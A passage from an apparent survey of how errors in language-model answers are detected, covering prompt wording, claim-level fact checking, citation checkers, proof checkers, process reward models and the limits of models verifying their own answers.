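### How wording changes the result

A small change to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of method. Phalod compared the standard prompt with one that presented the task as auditing an answer. On TruthfulQA, the audit prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, taking it from worse than the average log-probability to slightly better, but it made almost no difference for Qwen-7B. On ARC-Challenge, it changed no model's score by more than 0.026. The wording evidently matters most when the signal is already weak.

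Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, found a similar effect in a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images. The model answered a question, judged its answer with a yes-or-no prompt, and tried again if the verdict was no. Across five wordings of the prompt, final accuracy on general questions about photographs ranged from 47.2% to 52.4%. The wording that worked best for those questions was not the best for questions about tables. These figures measure error detection only indirectly, because they also depend on how well the model answers the second time.

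More elaborate checks didn't help this model. Its accuracy on the photographs was 51.7% when it wrote and answered one checking question before its verdict, 50.6% with two questions and 50.2% with three. Accuracy fell in the same way on science questions and tables. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model that is unsure about an answer will also write poor questions about it. These results seem to conflict with the gain that Samanta and colleagues got from Chain-of-Verification, though the models, tasks and measures all differ.

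Zhao and colleagues measured how the prompt's wording affected error detection. With their full prompt, a set of 20 checks rejected 14% of right MATH solutions and accepted 17% of wrong ones. Without the instruction to rewrite the solution first, the figures were 16% and 18%. Splitting the solution and checking each piece in a separate conversation raised them to 19% and 23%. Breaking up the check helped GPT-3.5 in the SelfCheck experiments, but there Miao and colleagues gave the model the facts each step depended on.

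Since no single wording is best everywhere, Zhu and colleagues average the scores from five prompts, after training the model to make each score more accurate. They show why this should help. If the error of each score has a variance of at most σ² and any two errors have a correlation of at most ρ, the expected squared error of the average over K prompts is at most

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With five prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 60% of σ², and no number of prompts could bring it below 50%. The result also assumes that each prompt's score is right on average. This assumption fails when a model has learned a false fact, because its scores are then likely to be too high under every wording.

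## Checking against documents, tools and trained verifiers

If a model has learned a false fact, rewording the question will not expose the error, but checking an encyclopedia may. Detectors that use outside resources can therefore catch mistakes that the model repeats every time. But they depend on the quality of those resources. Document collections have gaps, tools can test only what someone has put into a form they accept, and trained verifiers learn from labels that are often wrong.

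### Splitting an answer into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that most document-based detectors still follow. The detector first splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then searches a trusted collection for passages relevant to each fact and judges whether they support it. The answer's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported.

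Suppose a biography says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes in chemistry. The sentence makes four claims: her place of birth, the year, the number of prizes and their subject. An encyclopedia supports the first three but not the fourth, since one of the prizes was in physics, so the sentence scores 0.75. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide either the error or the three correct claims. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported claims.

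Wei and colleagues (2024) extended the method from Wikipedia to the open web in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their detector, SAFE, rewrites each fact so it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name, and drops facts irrelevant to the question. A language model then runs several Google searches for each remaining fact before giving a verdict.

FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates all three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Medical advice meets them less well, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date and studies often disagree. The score also ignores omissions, so a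 model can raise it by writing less.

The automatic version of FActScore estimates a model's overall score with an error of less than 2%, but its error rate on individual facts can be higher because opposite mistakes cancel out. If a detector wrongly accepts 10 facts out of 100 and wrongly rejects another 10, the overall score is exactly right, though the detector misjudged 20 facts. Someone who wants to flag individual claims therefore needs to know how often the detector wrongly accepts or rejects them.

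### Contradicted or not found

An unsupported fact may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from a search-based chatbot that annotators had marked as unsupported. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the annotators had read the whole page, which often just didn't mention the fact, such as an actor's donations to charity. Three more were annotation mistakes, typically because the information was on a page other than the person's own. For instance, one man's job at a newspaper appeared only on the newspaper's page.

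A claim's absence from a source is good evidence of an error only if the source would probably have included the claim if it were true. Wikipedia would almost certainly list a film star's best-known films, but not every donation the star made.

In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of detector on chatbots' answers to medical questions, distinguishing contradicted claims from those without evidence. For each claim, the detector retrieved ten passages from a collection of 30 million from research papers, clinical references and textbooks. A language model, GPT-5.4, then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, no evidence, or ambiguous if the passages disagreed. The main test used 225 sentences that clinicians had marked as wrong. Five clinicians reviewed them and confirmed factual errors in only 86, leaving 139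 correct sentences for comparison. The table shows how the results depend on which verdicts count as a flag. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Verdicts that count as a flag | Wrong sentences flagged | Right sentences flagged (false alarms) | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 26% | 12% | 56% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 42% | 29% | 47% |
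| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 56% | 39% | 47% |

Counting missing evidence as an error catches more mistakes, but the extra flags are hardly more accurate than flagging sentences at random, which would be right 38% of the time in this sample. False alarms may be rarer on ordinary text, because a clinician had previously judged every correct sentence in this sample to be wrong. However, the reviewing clinicians also saw the verdicts and reasoning of six language models, which could have moved their labels closer to the detector's.

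The same detector did much better on SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from scientific abstracts, where it refuted 81% of the false claims. The collection contained about 90% of the papers that hold the evidence for SciFact, but only 14% of the sources for CovidFact, a set of claims about COVID-19. The detector refuted only 34% of the false claims in CovidFact. Treating missing evidence as an error raised the share caught to 68%, and 83% of the flags were still correct. But two thirds of the claims in CovidFact are false, so random flags would be correct about two thirds of the time. The rule would perform far worse on mostly accurate text.

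### Why better searches did not fix the medical detector

Huang and colleagues compared four search methods. The detector gave a verdict of "no evidence" for 26% of the claims when it used MedCPT, a widely used medical search method, but for only 8% when it used the best general-purpose one. The share of claims judged "supported" rose from 65% to 78%, but the share judged "refuted" rose only from 5% to 7%, so the share of wrong sentences that the detector refuted increased only from 20% to 26%. Searching Google instead of the fixed collection lowered the share of wrong sentences refuted to 17%.

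Many of the passages the searches found were on topic but couldn't settle the claim. A language model graded passages on whether they matched the subject and patient group, came from a reliable source, supported or contradicted the claim, and were complete. Only 14.5% of the best method's passages met all these conditions. In one of the researchers' examples, the claim is that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, while the passage gives a dose of 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. To compare the two, the detector has to assume a weight and check that the passage applies to adults.

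GPT-5.4 reasoned best but did not catch the most errors. Its reasoning was sound at every stage for 89% of claims, and it refuted 26% of the wrong sentences. Mistral Small 3, a much smaller model, reasoned soundly for 64% of claims but refuted 35% of the wrong sentences. Huang and colleagues attribute Mistral's higher rate mostly to luck. Mistral often treated a passage as a refutation when it didn't contradict the claim, which led it to flag more sentences, whether right or wrong. The difference also amounts to only eight of the 86 wrong sentences. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at greater length used eight times as many tokens and caught no more errors.

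Huang and colleagues conclude that these failures are fundamental limits of retrieving passages and then judging them, which goes further than their evidence. Their main experiments used the claim itself as the search query and gave the model ten passages, whereas a doctor checking a dose would search again after an unhelpful result. The researchers suggest search agents guided by their list of error types, but they didn't test one.

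### Checking citations

Citations are easier to check, because databases list most published papers and one that appears in none of them probably doesn't exist. The company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and found fabricated citations in 53. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested citation checkers on real references from machine-learning conferences and on references with invented or altered details. Some of the altered ones had authors from another paper or a title with one or two wrong words. The test covers only bibliographic details, not whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

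The table gives results for selected checkers on 1,119 references. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication, and bibtex-updater is a rule-based program that compares a reference with several databases. The last column is calculated for a conference where 2% of citations are fabricated, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic.

| Checker | Fabrications caught | Real references flagged (false alarms) | Share of flags that are true at 2% |
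|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookup | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no lookup | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, no lookup | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

The DOI lookup misses most fabrications because it checks only that the identifier exists. A fake reference that uses another paper's DOI passes.

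Letting a language model look things up increased both the false alarms it raised and the fabrications it caught. In an earlier run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 13% of real references from memory and 43% when it could call bibtex-updater. According to Kim and colleagues, the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. Suppose each of three databases contains 90% of real papers, and the gaps are independent. Then 27% of real papers are missing from at least one database, but only 0.1% are missing from all three. A checker that flags a reference after any failed lookup will therefore raise many false alarms even with good databases. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every source lacks it or a source contradicts its details, and sending the remaining doubtful cases to a person.

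In their best arrangement, bibtex-updater first sorts references into verified, fabricated and uncertain, and a language model investigates only the uncertain ones. The checker then flags any that remain unresolved. The researchers treat the result as an upper limit because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test's list of error types. Also, most of the fabrications are artificial edits of real references, which may be easier or harder to catch than the ones models invent.

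Recent papers are a problem for every approach. When Kim and colleagues tested papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate without lookups rose from 41% to 76%. Databases also take time to add new papers, so their gaps are correlated, and a new paper may be missing from all of them.

Checkers also differ in what they count as an error. Citing a real paper with the wrong conference is a mistake, but the reference isn't invented. If flags on such references count as false positives, bibtex-updater alone does better than the two-stage arrangement. Anyone who uses a citation checker to reject papers has to decide first what counts as an error.

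### What a tool can guarantee

A tool can check an answer without relying on a language model's judgement. Stechly and colleagues, for example, used programs to check GPT-4's plans and graph colourings. The check covers only what the tool tests, and a person or a model must first translate the answer into a form the tool accepts.

A calculator, as used in CRITIC, can verify only the arithmetic. In the earlier example about Dana's weekend pay, the wrong answer of $286 would pass, because 22 hours at $13 an hour is $286. The calculator can't detect that the 22 hours mistakenly include Friday's.

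A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected result. Passing shows that the program works on those inputs, but it may still fail on others. Failing doesn't prove that the program is wrong, because the test may be wrong or too strict. For example, if the task is to write a function that rejects negative numbers, and the test also requires an error message that wasn't in the task description, a correct solution without that message will fail.

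Flawed tests have distorted results on SWE-bench Verified, a major benchmark that gives models real problems from open-source software projects and grades their repairs by running tests. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI audited some of these tests and found that many rejected correct solutions. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because of the flawed tests and partly because models had seen some of its problems in training.

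A proof checker such as Lean applies fixed logical rules to every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. The checker doesn't verify the translation from ordinary mathematics, so the formal statement may differ from the one the mathematician meant to prove.

*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that a formal version of Anthropic's solution to the problem passed computer proof checkers, and that Anthropic's researchers also confirmed the argument. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, a kind of vector space with lengths and angles, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace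 and the whole space. The five-page paper, which Anthropic posted on December 2 and its model Claude signed, proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample.

That check would have been worthless if the formal statement had left out the words "infinite-dimensional". A one-dimensional space has no subspaces besides zero and itself, so every operator on it would count as a counterexample. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. This is usually much less work than checking the proof and doesn't require understanding how it works.

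### How trained verifiers get their labels

Most written reasoning has no exact test of this kind, so researchers train models to judge it. A process verifier scores each step. Papers usually call it a process reward model, because developers also use its scores as rewards when they train other models. The verifiers discussed here read text, whereas Li and Zhu's reader, which also learns from labelled solutions, reads hidden states.

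The easiest way to label a solution is by whether its final answer matches a known one. These outcome labels miss wrong reasoning that reaches a right answer, and they are least reliable on the hardest problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions to mathematics problems written by twelve open models of the time. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on the MATH dataset and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which has olympiad-level problems.

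Experts can mark the steps instead, but even they find this difficult. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see a reference solution. Three of up to five annotators had to agree on where the first mistake was, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions during labelling. The annotators marked only the first mistake because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. For example, if a solution has x = 2 where x should be 3, the next line may be valid algebra with the wrong number.

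To avoid human marking, many developers have a model continue the solution several times from each step and count how often it reaches the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines the two usual labels for K continuations:

soft label = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

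If three of eight continuations from a step succeed, its soft label is 0.375 and its hard label is 1. Some developers save work by looking only for the first wrong step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes finding it with a binary search, which tests a step near the middle and then continues in the half that should contain the mistake. A 16-step solution then needs about four tests instead of 16.

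These labels measure whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose that on a hard problem, only 10% of continuations succeed even after a correct step. All eight will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the hard label will then mark the correct step as wrong. On an easier problem, a model may correct an earlier mistake and reach the right answer in 20% of continuations. At least one of eight will then succeed 83% of the time, and the hard label will mark the wrong step as correct.

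### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a detector can find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. It contains 3,400 solutions. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the detector names the exact first wrong step, and c the share of correct solutions that it passes, the score is

F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

A detector that passes everything has an F1 of zero, as does one that finds a fault in every solution.

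In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this test to compare sources of step labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter verifiers, each on labels from a different source. The table gives F1 in per cent, with the problems getting harder from left to right.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
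|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marking | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Continuations (older Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

Human labels gave the best average with the least data, but the solutions in that set also came from different models and problems. The judge's labels and the newer continuation labels can be compared more directly because both covered the same 860,000 solutions. The continuation labels did better than the judge's on grade-school problems but much worse on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on continuation labels passed only 54% of correct solutions and found the first mistake in 12% of flawed ones. This fits the arithmetic above, since continuations from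 correct steps often fail on hard problems.

The order was almost reversed when the same verifiers were used to choose the best of eight solutions. The chosen answers were right 65.9% of the time with the newer continuation labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. These differences are small, and a majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. Choosing answers is a poor test of a process verifier because it gives full credit for a right answer with faulty reasoning. Several published verifiers gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mainly judging the final answer.

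Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution for training only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first mistake was. In their first experiment, this left about 40% of the data, but the resulting verifier did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final verifiers reached an average F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Even the larger verifier located the mistake in only 58% of the solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step.

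Research in 2026 has tried to reduce the need for step labels further. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a process verifier with only one label per solution. On questions from 14 subjects, including law, physics and health, the verifier found first errors with an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a verifier trained on step labels. However, the researchers derived each solution's label from the step labels, counting a solution as wrong if any step was wrong, so someone labelling new solutions would still have to check each one in full, though they wouldn't have to record where the mistake was. Labels based on the final answer alone would take less work but be less accurate. Automatically generated step labels can also produce poor verifiers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a verifier trained this way.

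### Harder problems and stronger solvers

The solutions in ProcessBench came from models that are now old. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Most of these problems call for an open-ended answer, such as a proof. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps, and they marked a correct claim as wrong if it wasn't adequately justified.

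The 72-billion-parameter verifier from Zhang and colleagues scored an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. GPT-5, which was prompted but not specially trained as a verifier, scored 69.7. Pandit and colleagues explain that weak verifiers pass nearly every step. When the trained verifier judged each step separately, its scores imply that it passed about 90% of correct steps and caught only about 22% of wrong ones.

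Some of this weakness may come from the fixed threshold that Pandit and colleagues used to turn the trained verifiers' scores into verdicts. They don't report how well the scores rank the steps. Adjusting the threshold would be a simple first remedy, but it would require labelled steps from the new kind of problem.

Finding the first mistake is harder than judging single steps, partly because a detector has to judge every step up to the mistake correctly. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on symbolic reasoning problems. The best, Gemini-3.1, judged 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of cases. If a detector has the same step accuracy and its mistakes are independent, it will find a mistake in the third step 83% of the time (0.941³). The gap alone is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion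 that locating the first error is more than ordinary step classification.

### Verifiers for written proofs

Proofs in ordinary language have no final number to compare, and many have no formal version that a program could check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier writes an analysis of the proof and then gives a score s′. Its reward in training depends on the expert's score s:

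reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

When a proof deserves 0, the verifier earns this reward in full for scoring it 0, even if it invented the fault it describes. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on samples of the verifier's analyses that experts had graded, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned these grades, so they aren't independent evidence that the verifier invents fewer faults.

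In the last two rounds of training, the models produced the labels without human help. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checked every analysis that reported a fault. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with that score. It received 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault, and the researchers could discard unclear cases or send them to experts. This method takes little human work, but if both models consistently overlook a mistake, the flawed proof is labelled 1 and used to train the next verifier. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

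The best evidence for the verifier is indirect. The researchers also trained a model to write proofs and to check them in the same way. It generated many proofs for each competition problem and revised them until one passed all 64 checks or it ran out of attempts. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Its proofs for the problems it solved passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its proofs. A user would also want to know how often a wrong proof passes all 64 checks, but a few dozen competition problems are too few to measure a low rate.

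### Moving a verifier to another subject

A verifier trained on one subject may not recognise the errors that matter in another. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical reasoning. The researchers took correct chains of reasoning from medical questions and had language models insert errors of 14 types, such as an invented test result, a wrong number or a missing safety check. Physicians reviewed the labels. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier on 6,870 questions and tested it on 6,500 others.

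The medical verifier located the first error in 89.0% of the flawed chains. It also worked reasonably well on mathematics without further training, beating six of nine mathematics-trained verifiers on ProcessBench. Verifiers trained on mathematics, however, missed most of the clinical errors. This is probably because medical reasoning also contains contradictions, wrong numbers and faulty inferences, while training on mathematics doesn't teach a verifier to notice that a drug is unsafe for a particular patient.

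The result on medical questions probably overstates how well the verifier would detect a model's own mistakes. The same procedure inserted the errors in the training and test sets, so the verifier could have learned to recognise signs of editing. Pandit and colleagues raise a similar concern that the inserted errors in an older benchmark may not resemble the mistakes models make naturally. The success on ProcessBench, whose errors are natural, suggests that the medical verifier learned more than how to spot signs of editing.

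A verifier trained on artificial problems transferred less well. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* trained a verifier on symbolic reasoning and tested it on ProcessBench. The verifier's F1 rose steadily as the training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000 examples but remained low. A program can label every step of a symbolic problem exactly, but here accurate labels didn't make up for the difference in subject.

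The medical verifier caught 6.55 percentage points more of the errors when trained on physician-reviewed labels instead of unreviewed ones, and its false-alarm rate on error-free chains fell from 5.6% to 2.1%. It still missed nearly half of the errors where a necessary earlier step was omitted and about a third of those where a safety check was omitted. Such errors are hard to catch because the text contains no false sentence to flag. Adding examples of these omissions to the training data raised the share caught by 7.4 percentage points for earlier steps and 20.2 points for safety checks.

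## How far detection depends on the model's own ability

Probes, self-checks and comparisons of samples all depend on what the model has learned. If a model has learned that aluminium is the lightest structural metal (magnesium is), it may give the wrong answer every time and approve it when prompted to check it. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are harder to detect.

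### Errors the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat a wrong answer. They took the greedy answer to each question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. The table gives their counts for the trivia questions in TriviaQA and the share of errors calculated from them.

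| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
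| Qwen2.5, 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues describe the number of self-consistent errors as stable or rising with model size. More exactly, it rises among the smallest models, which probably rarely give the same answer 16 times in a row, and then levels off or falls a little. Other errors fall much faster, so in the largest models about three errors in ten are self-consistent. The counts also depend on the sampling. They drop steeply as the first few samples are added and level off after about ten, and a higher temperature would probably produce fewer repeats.

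The aluminium answer is one of the paper's examples. The researchers found the same claim on blogs, which may have been part of the training data. In another example, a model confuses the new moon with the full moon. The researchers could not confirm the cause of either error because they had no access to the training data.

To compare detectors, they built two test sets for each model with the same number of wrong answers. The wrong answers in one set were all self-consistent errors, and the other set had none of these. They did this for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on science questions from SciQ. The table averages the eight AUROCs for each detector. The "second model" rows add a probe on another model's hidden states.

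| Detector | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy goes from the best untrained detector to the worst, and its score below 0.5 follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has an entropy of zero, the least suspicious score possible. If 90% of the right answers are also unanimous, the error ties with those and ranks as less suspect than the other 10%, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, probably because the detector's ten samples were not always unanimous.

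Selecting errors by the same property that a detector measures is bound to make the detector look bad, so 0.46 is a poor guide to its performance on an ordinary mix of errors. Because AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, we can estimate that performance from the averages in the table. Semantic entropy would score 0.86 if 5% of errors were self-consistent and 0.75 if 30% were. A user who replaces a small model with a large one could therefore see sampling agreement get worse at ranking errors, even though the new model makes far fewer of them.

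### What a second model's hidden states recover

The probes lose less than the other detectors on self-consistent errors, but they still lose 0.10 when trained on the same dataset and 0.14 when trained on the other one. To recover some of this, Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and the answer, trained a separate probe on its hidden states, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × score from the generator's probe + λ × score from the second model's probe

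They chose λ on validation data, although setting it to 0.5 also worked well. The combination recovered a little over half of what the probes had lost, whichever dataset the probes were trained on.

The researchers' explanation is that models rarely share self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-7B made one, each of five other models made the same error in only 5% to 29% of cases. This measure is strict because it counts a second model only if that model also gives the same wrong answer in every sample. A model that guesses a different wrong answer each time doesn't count, but it may be no better at recognising the error.

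The second model's size mattered more than its family. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent trivia errors, the generator's own probe had an AUROC of 0.866. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.871 with Qwen and 0.883 with Llama. Adding a model with about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.938 with Qwen and 0.951 with Llama. Most of the improvement is probably because the larger model can answer more of the questions correctly. If so, a user who can run the larger model might do better to have it answer the questions.

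### Models as judges of themselves and of others

Prompted checks show a similar pattern. Lu and colleagues had 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. Models then judged solutions, reasoning step by step before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". They compared how well models checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families. They counted the base version of a model, before instruction and reasoning training, as a separate family. The main comparison uses the 21 models with such training.

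Verifier gain measures the benefit of a verifier as the rise in the share of right answers when a user keeps only those the verifier accepts. In a test of this measure, solvers tried again until a verifier accepted an answer, for up to ten attempts. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement across 144 pairs of models, and its predictions became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and more accurate solvers gained no more from it than weaker ones. Gains were slightly larger when the verifier came from the same model family as the solver, and largest when it came from a different family. More accurate solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers produced by themselves or other models in their family. They accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. Overall accuracy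 can hide this problem, because a model that is right 90% of the time can score 90% as its own verifier by approving all its answers.

Lu and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity between the solver and the verifier. They turned each solution into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how close the two models' vectors were for the same problems. The closer the vectors were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. The verifier also accepted more wrong answers when it assigned a higher probability to the solver's text, which was the second measure of similarity.

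Reasoning training raised solver accuracy in both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. However, the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers than the base versions did, and gained less from checking themselves. They gained more than the base versions from checking other model families' answers, and this increase was larger for Qwen3.

One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem, so a separate check would mostly repeat what they have done. The researchers searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but writing "wait" doesn't prove that a model has checked anything, and the four families differ in many other ways. A stronger test would stop a reasoning model from checking as it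 solves and see whether a separate check becomes more useful.

### Familiar errors or just harder ones

Some of the difference between self-checking and cross-family checking comes from the solver's accuracy. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the same verifier gives a gain of only 6 points, because there are few errors left to remove. A strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong solver, whereas most of the models it checks in other families are weaker. The averages in the study by Lu and colleagues don't hold the solver's accuracy constant.

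False acceptances avoid this problem because they count only wrong answers, but a strong solver's mistakes may be harder for any verifier to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and its statistical analysis allowed for this difference in difficulty and for verifiers that accept too many answers in general. The odds that a verifier would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. If a verifier accepts 40% of comparable errors by other models, those ratios mean that it accepts 61% to 85% of its own. Models therefore seem to be biased towards accepting their own mistakes, at least in this subject.

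### Why an earlier study found gains that grow with scale

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this in *Mind the Gap*, reporting that larger models gain more from checking themselves. They sampled 128 answers to each problem from base models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, had each model check its own answers, and kept those that passed. They measured the rise in accuracy, which is the same as verifier gain, and a relative gain, which divides the rise on each problem by the room left for improvement.

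Only the relative gain grew steadily with training compute. The results below are for Qwen2 on GSM8K, with a yes-or-no check after step-by-step reasoning.

| Parameters | Accuracy of all answers | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 1.3 | 4.5% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.4 | 16.5% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.5 | 20.2% |

The gain in points barely changes from 7 to 72 billion parameters, which is much closer to what Lu and colleagues found, so much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Training explains some of the rest. When Song and colleagues repeated the test with chat and instruction-tuned models, the trend disappeared for two Qwen families but held for Llama 2, though they tested only three Llama 2 models.

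They also varied the generator and the verifier separately, which helps explain the flat gain. A stronger verifier raised the gain, while a stronger generator lowered it because its errors were harder to detect. When a model checks itself, a more capable model is stronger in both roles, so the two effects partly cancel out. In another experiment, they repeatedly trained each model on those of its own answers that had passed the check. The gain fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, as one would expect if a model that has already learned from its own checks benefits little from checking again.

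A model also needs a minimum level of ability to check solutions. The smallest models gained almost nothing from most kinds of check, even though they solved some problems. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing. With the 72-billion-parameter model, 26% of the solutions it accepted were right, compared with 9% of all solutions.

### Training a model to check itself

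Developers can also train a model to check its own answers. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on examples in which a model tries a problem, judges its attempt and tries again if it judges the attempt wrong. They then used reinforcement learning, which in one version rewarded the model each time it judged an attempt correctly. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 51.0% to 81.6% on 500 MATH problems. They emphasise that this took only 3,100 examples, but the reinforcement learning used another 10,000 problems.

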